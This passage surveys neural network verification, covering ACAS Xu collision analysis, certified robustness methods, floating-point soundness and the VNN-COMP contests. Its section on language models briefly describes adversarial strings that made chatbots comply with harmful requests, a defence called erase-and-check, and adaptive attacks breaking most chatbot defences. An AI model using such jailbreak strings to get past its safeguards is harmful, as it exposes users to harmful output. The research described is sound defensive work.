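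Property 3 shows how little an open-loop proof can guarantee. Two aircraft that meet its conditions are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same altitude, they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time, so they will collide even if the network satisfies the property. The proof does rule out a network that fails to react to an imminent collision, but advice has to come much earlier to be useful.

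In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) worked out the positions and speeds at which ACAS X's advice is safe, given how aircraft move. Katz and colleagues suggested combining an earlier version of that analysis with their own to check that following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove safety for the whole closed loop. They made every assumption in the system's favour. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft carries out each advisory exactly and at once. Instead of simulating forwards from possible starting points, they worked backwards from collisions:

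1. Take every state in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally, with no vertical separation. Divide these states into small sets, 1,267,200 of them in the first attempt.
2. For each set and each advisory, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round these earlier states to a grid and run the networks on them. Keep the states in which the networks would have issued that advisory.
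4. Repeat until no states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. In the second case, there is a path from a safe distance to a collision.
5. Replay the path on the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft no longer collide, make the grid finer and start again.

The rounding reduces the proof to a finite number of ordinary runs of the network. The method does not require analysing individual neurons, and it works for a network of any size or type, provided it has few inputs.

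It usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one example, a fast intruder comes into range and the system immediately advises a turn, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran thought that a longer range might fix this. A second example worried them more. The intruder approaches from behind, and the aircraft is already moving out of its path when the system turns it back. In a third, which lasts 159 seconds, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder crosses directly behind the aircraft, so the input θ jumps from −π to π even though the geometry has barely changed.

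A property about a single run might have caught the jump in θ, if someone had written one. The slow-aircraft case is harder because advising an immediate turn looks right at every step.

Bak and Tran then looked for conditions under which they could prove safety. They succeeded for aircraft speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof applies only to the system with rounded inputs, and few unmanned aircraft reach even the lowest speed it covers, nearly 700 miles per hour. At 964 feet per second, slightly below that range, they found another collision in the original system.

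Some earlier closed-loop studies covered only small sets of starting states. Another proved safety only for a simpler system, with smaller networks and fixed speeds, which took 227 hours of processor time. *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* introduced closed-loop benchmarks so that researchers could compare their methods on the same encounters.

The collisions are rare. When Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude, about 17 on average ended in a near collision, typically between an intruder flying at almost 700 miles per hour and an aircraft flying at about 90. For aircraft that started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07. Bak and Tran chose the speeds and angles uniformly at random, so these figures are not estimates of the risk in real airspace. Earlier simulations, which used realistic manoeuvres and noisy sensors,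 put the probability of a near collision at about 1 in 10,000.

No collision avoidance system can prevent every collision, since two aircraft can already be too close for any turn to help. Engineers therefore usually compare the number of near collisions with and without the system. By this measure, a system can be well worth having even if it occasionally causes a collision, as in the example of the intruder approaching from behind. Bak and Tran's result is compatible with the system being worthwhile in this sense, but it refutes the stronger claim that a formal proof would have been meant to establish, that the aircraft is safe whenever it follows the networks' advice.

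Bak and Tran analysed the networks but not the table the networks were trained to copy, so some of the collisions may come from the table's own advice and others from compressing it into networks.

### The standard still uses tables

The networks were an early prototype, so none of this put passengers at risk. The American standard is DO-386, *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (RTCA, 2020), which runs to 1,935 pages. RTCA, which writes technical standards for aviation, developed it alongside its European counterpart, EUROCAE, and their committees met jointly three months before it was published (RTCA, 2020).

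EUROCAE's standard of the same title (2020) describes separate modules for vertical and horizontal advice, and its scope refers readers elsewhere for "the process of optimizing the lookup tables". It doesn't mention neural networks. Since the two committees worked together and the algorithm volumes have the same title, DO-386 almost certainly specifies lookup tables too. The European text also says that if its description of the algorithm conflicts with what the algorithm does, "the algorithm function is correct", so even in the standard, the final authority is the program rather than a separate statement of what it should do.

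Researchers have kept looking for a form of compression that a regulator could accept. Bak and Tran suggested keeping the rounding step in the aircraft. The system would then behave like a very large table, which an engineer could check entry by entry, while the networks would still take up little memory. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* proposes a hybrid. Engineers first identify the regions where the networks' advice differs from the table's in ways that could be dangerous, and store the table entries for those regions only. In flight, a simple check determines which region the aircraft is in and selects either the networks or the stored entries. The check plays much the same role as the limiter on NASA's F-15, except that the fallback is part of the table the networks were supposed to replace. The memory saved therefore depends on how much of the table the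 aircraft still has to carry.

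## Certified robustness of image classifiers

An image classifier takes thousands of pixel values as input, whereas each ACAS Xu network takes five. It also has no complete table of correct outputs like the one the ACAS Xu designers could check their networks against. Verification researchers probably took up image classifiers sooner than they otherwise would have because machine learning researchers needed proofs about them.

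From 2017 both communities worked on local robustness, sometimes in the same papers. Nicholas Carlini, who specialises in attacks on neural networks, wrote *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) with Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and David Dill, who had helped develop Reluplex. They used Reluplex to find the smallest change to an image that fools a small digit classifier, and proved that one popular defence had made that change about four times larger. This remains the closest technical collaboration between the two communities.

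### Defences that failed

An attacker who knows a network's weights can calculate how its error changes with each pixel. The attacker then repeatedly shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, keeping the total change within a fixed limit. Ordinary classifiers often have close to 0% accuracy against such attacks, according to *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022). The limit in that case is 0.5, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a typical photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, a change of this size moves each colour value by about a third of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

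Researchers proposed many defences, but most were later broken. In 2017 Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2018 they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on hiding the gradients that attacks follow, without removing the adversarial examples themselves. The three researchers broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

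The most successful defence was adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) pointed out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that the most anyone can usually say about such a network is that a particular attack failed. Because adversarial training came without a guarantee, machine learning researchers began to look for defences with proofs.

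### Interval and linear bounds

The simplest form of bound propagation tracks a range for each neuron, as Astrée does for each program variable. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints c and can vary by r on either side, its outputs before the ReLU have midpoints Wc + b and can vary by |W|r on either side. Here W is the layer's weight matrix, b is its bias vector, and |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. This takes little more computation than running the network twice.

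For the absolute value network from the first section, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives only y ≤ 2, because it bounds each neuron separately even though both depend on the same x.

Linear bounds keep this connection. Suppose a neuron's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. The straight line through the ReLU's values at the two ends lies above the ReLU everywhere in between:

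ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example, this gives

ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 and ReLU(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.5.

When the two bounds are added, x cancels and the result is y ≤ 1, which is exact.

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU and so gives a lower bound. For the network, this means y ≥ (α₁ − α₂)x. Slopes of 1 and 0 prove only that y ≥ −1, but equal slopes prove that y ≥ 0, which is exact again. Kaulen and colleagues describe how α-CROWN, part of a family of verifiers that began with CROWN in 2018, tunes the slopes by gradient ascent. This search for a good proof is much like the way researchers train a network.

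*Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2018) compared a fast method based on linear bounds with Reluplex on nearly 200 small networks. The fast method's overestimates of the output range were usually slight but occasionally large. It could efficiently handle a few thousand neurons on a laptop with a graphics processor, while Reluplex could take hours on a network of similar size.

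### Splitting the hard cases

Linear bounds can also be too loose. If v = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), again with x between −1 and 1, the true maximum of v is 0.5. Intervals give an upper bound of 1 and the best linear bound is 0.75, so neither can prove that v ≤ 0.6.

Branch and bound splits the query according to whether the first neuron is active. If x is negative, both neurons output 0, so v = 0. If x is at least 0, the first neuron outputs exactly x, and the second outputs at least x − 0.5, so

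v ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

Both cases are below 0.6, which completes the proof.

In a deep network, most splits concern neurons in the middle. Requiring such a neuron to be active restricts the possible inputs in a complicated way, which ordinary linear bounds ignore. β-CROWN adds this condition to the bound, multiplied by an adjustable weight that it also tunes. Later additions include cutting planes, extra inequalities that tighten the bounds. The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors, and its 2025 version can also discard parts of a case that the bounds have already settled.

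Even so, the number of cases can grow exponentially. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues wrote that no exact method had been shown to work on networks of more than about 100,000 neurons, and that networks of this size could be verified only if their training had made them less expressive.

### Training networks for verification

Certified training makes the network easier to verify in the first place. Every training method reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. For robustness, the relevant loss is the worst one that any allowed change to the image can cause. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network, but it lies between two numbers that are easier to obtain:

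loss from the best attack found ≤ worst possible loss ≤ loss calculated from bounds.

Adversarial training reduces the loss on perturbed images found by an attack, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training, in its original form, reduces a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, so progress in training also brings a proof of robustness closer.

Two groups introduced this approach at about the same time. Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang trained a network with one hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits, and proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise its error rate above 35%. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter used linear bounds on a deeper network and proved that its error rate on the same task could not exceed 5.8%. Steinhardt had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early agenda for ML safety research,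 which linked the work directly to that community.

At DeepMind, Sven Gowal, Pushmeet Kohli and others then trained networks with plain interval bounds and got better results, even though these are the loosest bounds. One reason is that training changes the network until the intervals fit it well. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma report in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that training with tighter bounds has consistently worked less well. A common explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss jump as the weights change, so the loss is harder to reduce.

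Training on interval bounds alone costs a lot of ordinary accuracy, so recent methods mix the two sides:

loss = (1 − α) × loss from an attack + α × loss from interval bounds.

This mixture is no longer an upper bound, so it proves nothing by itself. Proof requires a tool such as α,β-CROWN to check each test image separately after training.

Melis and colleagues also measured the effect of the interval term. They first trained a network only on adversarial examples, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. When an attacker could change each colour value by up to 2/255, this network still classified 72% of the test images correctly under a strong set of attacks. But α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. They then trained a second network of the same design to imitate the first while keeping its interval bounds tight.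 It withstood attacks on 68% of images, and the verifier proved robustness for 65%. The first network may well have been more robust, but almost none of its robustness was provable.

### Randomized smoothing

None of these methods worked at the scale of ImageNet in 2019. Cohen and colleagues avoided the difficulty by proving something about a different classifier, built around the network:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel.
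2. Classify each copy with the original network.
3. Return the most common answer.

Suppose the most common answer has a probability of at least p_A, and every other answer has a probability of at most p_B. Then no change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, R is about 0.64. Raising p_A to 0.99 and lowering p_B to 0.01 increases R to about 1.16.

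Suppose there are two classes. An attacker moves the image by a distance d, and the defender knows only that the network assigned class A to a share p_A of the noisy copies of the original image. Among networks that fit this description, the worst for the defender has a flat boundary between the classes, at right angles to the attacker's move. For this network, the share of noisy copies in class A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which is still more than half if d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R here. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about the network.

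Mathias Lecuyer and others had proposed the same construction earlier, as PixelDP, with a weaker guarantee. Both versions are attractive because the proof doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so the network can be of any size or design.

However, nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for the 50,000 images of the standard test at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Classifying an image without certifying it took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier then declined to answer for 12% of images, and an attacker may be able to make it decline more often.

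The network also has to recognise very noisy images, which is difficult. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy photographs. Carlini and colleagues instead removed the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by cleaning up noisy pictures, and passed the result to an ordinary classifier. The basic version requires no retraining of either model and fits in fewer than 15 lines of code. For CIFAR-10 they also fine-tuned the classifier, which improved the results slightly.

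Randomized smoothing has produced the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet, but it draws little on formal methods. Its guarantee is statistical and applies to a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input, whereas α,β-CROWN verifies the network itself.

### Certified and ordinary accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right and for which a proof shows that no allowed change to the image alters the answer. The table compares early and recent results. Limits marked "per value" cap the change to each colour value separately, and the others cap the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

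| Dataset | Limit on change | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per value | Interval training, retuned | 67.5% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per value | Melis and colleagues, 2026 | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | Interval training, retuned | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | Melis and colleagues, 2026 | 53.7% | 35.8% |
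| CIFAR-10 | Distance 0.5 | PixelDP | 44% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance 0.5 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022, with fine-tuning | 91.2% | 65.5% |
| ImageNet | Distance 0.5 | PixelDP | 33% | 16% |
| ImageNet | Distance 0.5 | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 67% | 49% |
| ImageNet | Distance 0.5 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 82.8% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet | Distance 0.5 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 79% | 74% |

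Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) report the best ImageNet figure in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They trained the classifier on the mistakes a diffusion model makes when it removes noise. Their test used only 100 images, so the margin of error is several percentage points, and the lead over Carlini and colleagues, who used 1,000 images, may be due to chance. At a distance of 1.0, however, they certified 64% of images, compared with 37% for Cohen and colleagues, a difference too large to be due to chance.

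Progress has been slowest on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where Melis and colleagues improved on well-tuned interval training by only half a percentage point. SortNet, a network designed to limit how fast its output can change, reaches 40.4% certified accuracy at this setting, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls methods of this type the unquestioned leaders there.

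Some certification methods rely on a Lipschitz constant, which Zakrzewski used to bound a fuel gauge between grid points. For a deep network, the usual estimate multiplies the constants of all the layers, which generally gives a number too large to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks with up to two billion weights from matrices that only rotate or reflect their inputs, so the constant for the whole network is 1. On ImageNet, the largest network had 41% ordinary accuracy and certified 22.4% of images at a distance of 1.0. The certified figure is far below those for randomized smoothing, but the guarantee does not depend on sampling. Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% rate of false certificates unacceptable where security is critical.

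Speed has improved more clearly. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) introduced a method that certifies an ImageNet image in six seconds, compared with 52 minutes for one diffusion-based method in its tests. The faster method certifies almost as many images at a distance of 0.5. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that is 9 to 12 times faster than the leading diffusion methods but less accurate on ImageNet.

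### Are small pixel changes the real threat?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues disputed the premise of this research, that an attacker must keep changes too small to notice. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, had helped to discover adversarial examples. They looked for realistic situations in which an attacker would face this limit and found no convincing one. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and one who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it or try different pictures until the filter makes an ordinary mistake.

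Carlini and other researchers gave a partial reply in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They argued that adversarial examples are worth studying not only for security, but also to measure a system's worst-case behaviour and to compare machine perception with human perception, since people aren't fooled by such changes. Another, practical argument is that if researchers cannot make a network reliable against tiny changes, which are easy to define, they are unlikely to make it reliable against fog or graffiti.

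Gilmer and colleagues seem right about security. A proof that covers changes up to a distance of 0.5 gives no protection against a sticker on a stop sign, which changes some pixels completely. The replies justify studying small changes, but they don't show that a certificate is evidence that a car is safe.

### The price in accuracy

A standard classifier labels about 98% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The network that Melis and colleagues certified against perturbations of up to 8/255 labels 54% correctly, and the verifier can prove robustness for only 36%. Engineers would rarely accept that many ordinary mistakes in exchange for protection against a rare attack.

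The loss of accuracy is much smaller for randomized smoothing at small distances. Carlini and colleagues started from an ImageNet classifier with 88.6% accuracy and kept 82.8% after smoothing. Larger models and extra training data also help. Hu and colleagues added artificial training images and reached 92.7% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 81.7% certified at a distance of only 36/255. It is still unclear whether the loss will become acceptable for larger changes. Part of it may be unavoidable, because some images that are close together belong to different classes, but this probably doesn't explain much of the loss at the limits in the table.

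### Proofs and rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions, and graphics processors may add the same numbers in different orders.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard took an ordinary trained network and a complete verifier, and looked for images that the verifier only just declared robust. Near these images they found adversarial examples within the supposedly safe limit. Randomized smoothing is also vulnerable to floating-point error. Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein (2023) constructed a case in which it certified a radius of 1.26 despite an adversarial example at a distance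 of 0.8. They also showed that generating the noise differently fixes the problem with almost no extra computation.

The usual remedy for other verifiers is to round every bound outwards, so that the range always contains the exact answer. The developers of PyRAT, a French verifier based on abstract interpretation, say that it remains sound under floating-point arithmetic. But *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), by Attila Szász and two colleagues, argues that even careful rounding isn't enough, because a range that contains the exact answer may not contain the answer a particular computer produces. The researchers built networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order of additions, and change their behaviour accordingly, and these networks fooled every verifier tested.

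These networks were designed to be malicious. In an honestly trained network, rounding errors are usually tiny compared with the margins in a proof, and requiring a slightly larger margin would probably be enough to cover them. The objection is more serious when the network comes from an untrusted supplier, because a certificate would then be most valuable and also easiest to defeat.

### Language models

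Researchers applied both main techniques to text. In 2019 Robin Jia, Raghunathan, Kerem Göksel and Liang used interval bounds to certify text classifiers against attacks that replace words with similar ones. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) cites earlier versions of randomized smoothing for word substitutions and for models that combine images with text. The software behind α,β-CROWN can compute bounds for transformers, the type of network used in language models.

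Chatbots are much harder to certify than image classifiers. They are far larger than the networks that α,β-CROWN usually handles, and they write long answers instead of choosing a label. It is also unclear what changes a certificate should cover, because an attacker can rewrite a whole request without changing its purpose. In 2023 Kolter, Carlini and Matt Fredrikson, who had all worked on certified robustness, were among the researchers who found meaningless strings of characters that made chatbots comply with harmful requests. The strings were long and conspicuous, far from small changes by any definition.

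Later that year, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, a defence that does offer a guarantee against such strings. It deletes words from the end of a request, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If an attacker has appended a string of limited length, one of these versions is the original request, so the defence catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught the original request. It guarantees nothing if the attacker rephrases the request and the filter misses the new wording.

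Most chatbot defences have no guarantee, and their history resembles that of the early image defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Carlini and others tested 12 chatbot defences with attacks adapted to each. Against most of them, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

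## The neural network verification competitions

Developers who report that a new verifier beats α,β-CROWN have usually chosen the networks, properties, hardware and rival tool's settings themselves. Older branches of formal methods address this problem by holding contests. SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true, have had one for decades. SV-COMP, the contest for software verifiers, reached its 15th edition in 2026, according to *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026). The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has been held every year since 2020. Its entrants describe their tools in short papers, an idea that Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, credits to SV-COMP.

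### A shared format and shared hardware

The VNN-COMP website, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, traces the contest to a 2019 workshop. Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University posted the first call for entries in February 2020 on *vnn-list*, a Google Groups mailing list for the field. SAIL (2020), a research group at Imperial College London that entered two tools in the first edition, reported that the organisers did not rank the entries and mainly wanted to standardise and share test problems. The group also supplied three of the test networks, all trained on handwritten digits.

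Since 2021, every test network has been stored in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, and every property has been written in VNN-LIB, a language whose notation comes from SMT solvers. As in SMT solving, a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. For local robustness, it gives the lowest and highest allowed value of each pixel, followed by the condition that some wrong label scores higher than the right one. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that methods for training networks to have certain properties lack such a formal language.

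The first version of VNN-LIB had no exact grammar. Each team wrote its own parser, and Ladner and colleagues report that the tools accepted slightly different files. Properties also could not compare a network's output with its input, so the designers of a benchmark on aircraft taxiing added connections that copied the network's inputs to its outputs. Version 2.0, released in December 2025, has a formal grammar and allows nonlinear conditions and several networks in one property. All 24 benchmarks in the main track of 2026 came in both the old and new formats.

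The organisers run every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines. Each team picks one of three equally priced machine types, one with 64 virtual processors and two with a graphics processor. Teams supply scripts that install their tool and start it with a given network, property and time limit.

### Ten points or minus 150

With 10 points for a correct answer and a loss of 150 for a wrong one, a tool that is right with probability p does better to answer than to give up only if

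10p − 150(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p must be above 93.75%. The organisers raised the penalty after 2022, and in 2025 they dropped a bonus for speed. Both changes favour caution, which makes sense for this kind of tool. An engineer whose verifier gives up knows that the network still needs testing, whereas a false proof is a reason to stop testing.

The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. A benchmark of 12 problems about control systems therefore counts as much as one of 1,080 problems about sentences. On the smaller benchmark, a tool loses more points for one wrong answer than it would gain by answering the other 11 problems correctly.

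The rules penalise unsound answers but do not forbid them. SobolBox, a tool from IIT Gandhinagar, samples a network's inputs and searches for its highest and lowest outputs. If the extremes it finds stay within the limits, it reports the property as proved, although its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV, from Vanderbilt, includes a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Under this scoring, a method that is right 99% of the time is well worth using, even though formal methods researchers would not consider its answers proofs.

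### Results in 2025 and 2026

Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. Kaulen and colleagues tested the other seven teams' tools on 16 benchmarks in a regular track and 9 in an extended track. In July 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and the regular track had 24 benchmarks and the extended track had 6. The table shows results for the regular track, where a perfect score was 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026. The 2025 organisers counted wrong answers twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that came within a millionth of violating the property.

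| Tool | Developers | Score 2025 | Wrong 2025 (strict / tolerant) | Score 2026 | Wrong 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois and others | 1,567 | 0 / 0 | 2,344 | 1 |
| vibecheck | Stony Brook | – | – | 2,279 | 0 |
| PyRAT | CEA-List, France | 1,228 | 0 / 2 | 1,814 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason | 1,430 | 5 / 17 | 1,726 | 94 |
| NNV | Vanderbilt | 796 | 0 / 19 | 1,150 | 0 |
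| CORA | TU Munich | 987 | 2 / 20 | 1,056 | 1 |
| Bright | Kent | – | – | 1,001 | 0 |
| n2v | Vanderbilt | – | – | 985 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen | – | – | 665 | 14 |
| ACT | New South Wales | – | – | 650 | 10 |
| nnenum | Stony Brook | 740 | 0 / 0 | 489 | 58 |
| SobolBox | IIT Gandhinagar | 593 | 55 / 437 | 451 | 2 |
| Agate | David Shriver (independent) | – | – | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN has won every ranked edition. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, list its victories from 2021 to 2025, and in 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, or 94%. The award certificate from VNN-COMP (2021) names Zico Kolter, one of the pioneers of certified training, among the winning team. So the tool that has dominated a formal methods contest came largely from machine learning researchers. The reports for both years conclude that the best tools have converged on its approach,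 bound propagation on graphics processors combined with branch and bound.

The verifier vibecheck was the surprise of 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who had earlier helped to find the collisions in ACAS Xu, built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It came second with no recorded errors, while nnenum, an older tool from the same group, came eleventh with 58. A language model can evidently write most of a competitive verifier. It is harder to say whether anyone should trust such a verifier, because the contest checks only some of a tool's answers and does not check its code.

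NeuralSAT finished fourth despite 94 wrong answers, which suggests that the penalty is milder than it looks. Agate scored zero after 955 errors, probably because the organisers do not let scores go negative. If that limit applies to each benchmark separately, a tool that has lost all its points on one benchmark can make dozens more mistakes there without lowering its score. The published error count also combines false proofs with claimed violations that lack a valid counterexample. Shriver attributed Agate's poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, which is a much less dangerous fault than a false proof.

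### Network size and difficulty

The contest has grown steadily. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) counts 20 benchmarks, compared with 30 two years later. The largest network, however, dates from 2022. These are some of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe:

| Benchmark | What the network does | Weights | Inputs that can vary |
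|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | Classifies ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 |
| cGAN | Generates images of a car ahead and estimates its distance | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifies small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| ViT | Classifies CIFAR-10 photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| ACAS Xu | Issues turn advisories | 13,000 | 5 |
| safeNLP | Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 30 |

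VGGNet16 is the largest network, but some of its 18 properties allow only one pixel to change, so few neurons switch on or off. The cGAN networks are also large, but only five input values vary. Success on either benchmark does not show that verifiers can handle every network of that size.

The two ViT networks are transformers adapted to images. They have two or three layers and three attention heads, which relate different parts of an image to each other. Because transformers are hard to verify, the designers kept the networks shallow and narrow and replaced one standard operation with a simpler one. Each colour value can change by at most 1/255. The networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

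In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers made many variants of a sentence by changing letters and words and asking a chatbot to rephrase it, and took the smallest box containing all the variants' lists. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. One version of the classifier recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. The proof covers the classifier's 4,000 weights but not the language model, and it doesn't cover any new rephrasing that falls outside the box.

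Even small networks can be very difficult to verify. The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes logic puzzles in networks of 100 to 35,000 weights. ReluSplitter rewrites an existing network as an equivalent one that is harder to verify. It changes neurons that were always on or always off within the input range so that they switch between the two.

Konstantin Kaulen's benchmark of networks from certified training is probably the best guide to the current limit of verification. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 image queries, and 5% remained unsettled. The worst case was a wide CIFAR-10 network with an allowed change of 2/255. It classified 85.4% of images correctly, and the verifier proved robustness for 60.3% but ran out of time on another 14.3%. The network's true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%. A narrower network of the same design had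 83.5% ordinary accuracy and 66.0% certified accuracy, slightly better than Melis and colleagues achieved at this setting. Because the verifier runs out of time on some images, certified accuracy may understate the progress in training.

Kaulen also entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries a standard attack, then linear bounds, and never splits a query. It solved 1,551 problems, or 46%, so nearly half of them do little to test the advanced methods.

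### Tuning, voting and organisers who compete

A random seed determines the exact problems for many benchmarks, so teams cannot prepare for each problem. But the networks are public before the tools are due, and teams can choose different settings for each benchmark. NNV's developers say they tailor their approach this way, while NeuralSAT runs without tuning. An engineer with a new network has no such settings to copy and may get worse results than those in the competition. In both 2025 and 2026, the organisers listed less tuning among their ideas for the future.

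Anyone can propose a benchmark, and it enters the regular track if at least half the entrants vote for it. This gives entrants a reason to vote for problems that their own tools can read and solve. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, one of them with outside colleagues. In some of these seven, the team removed the images that the original CROWN method could already verify. This left the problems on which the team's later refinements matter most, and rival tools might have solved some of the problems it removed.

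This bias probably doesn't explain why α,β-CROWN won, though. It averaged almost 98 points out of 100 across the regular track in 2026, which requires doing very well on other people's benchmarks too, and had a perfect score on the extended track. Voters haven't simply avoided hard problems either, since seven of the nine benchmarks in the 2025 extended track, including VGGNet16 and ViT, moved up to the regular track in 2026.

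The organisers also compete, and both general chairs, Johnson and Bak, entered tools in 2026. Automatic runs and public result files leave little room for favouritism, but when the same few dozen people write the tools, the problems and the rules, the contest can easily drift away from what users need.

### Problems with no known answer

For most problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a violation and another reports a proof, the organisers accept the violation if it comes with a valid counterexample, and otherwise accept the proof. This is fair to the entrants, but a false proof goes unnoticed whenever no other tool finds the counterexample. This is most likely to happen on difficult problems, which few tools can settle.

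SoundnessBench addresses this gap. Members of the α,β-CROWN team built its networks to have counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. Every property in the 2025 version was false, so a verifier that claimed to prove one almost certainly had a bug. Edoardo Manino built SAT ReLU from 50 logical formulas that have a solution and 50 that have none, so its answers are also known. One half of each network computes the formula, and the other half checks that every input is exactly 0 or 1.

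Even so, the organisers have not yet used these answers in scoring. The 2025 and 2026 reports both describe doing so as something to explore. It would be an easy improvement, and it is odd that a contest that penalises unsoundness so heavily still depends on entrants to catch each other's mistakes.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Checking a counterexample involves running the network on it and looking at the output. While preparing the 2025 results, the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another, as Wu (2025) told entrants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*. Rounding caused the discrepancy, so the organisers published two sets of results, in which the rankings differed only in fifth and sixth place.

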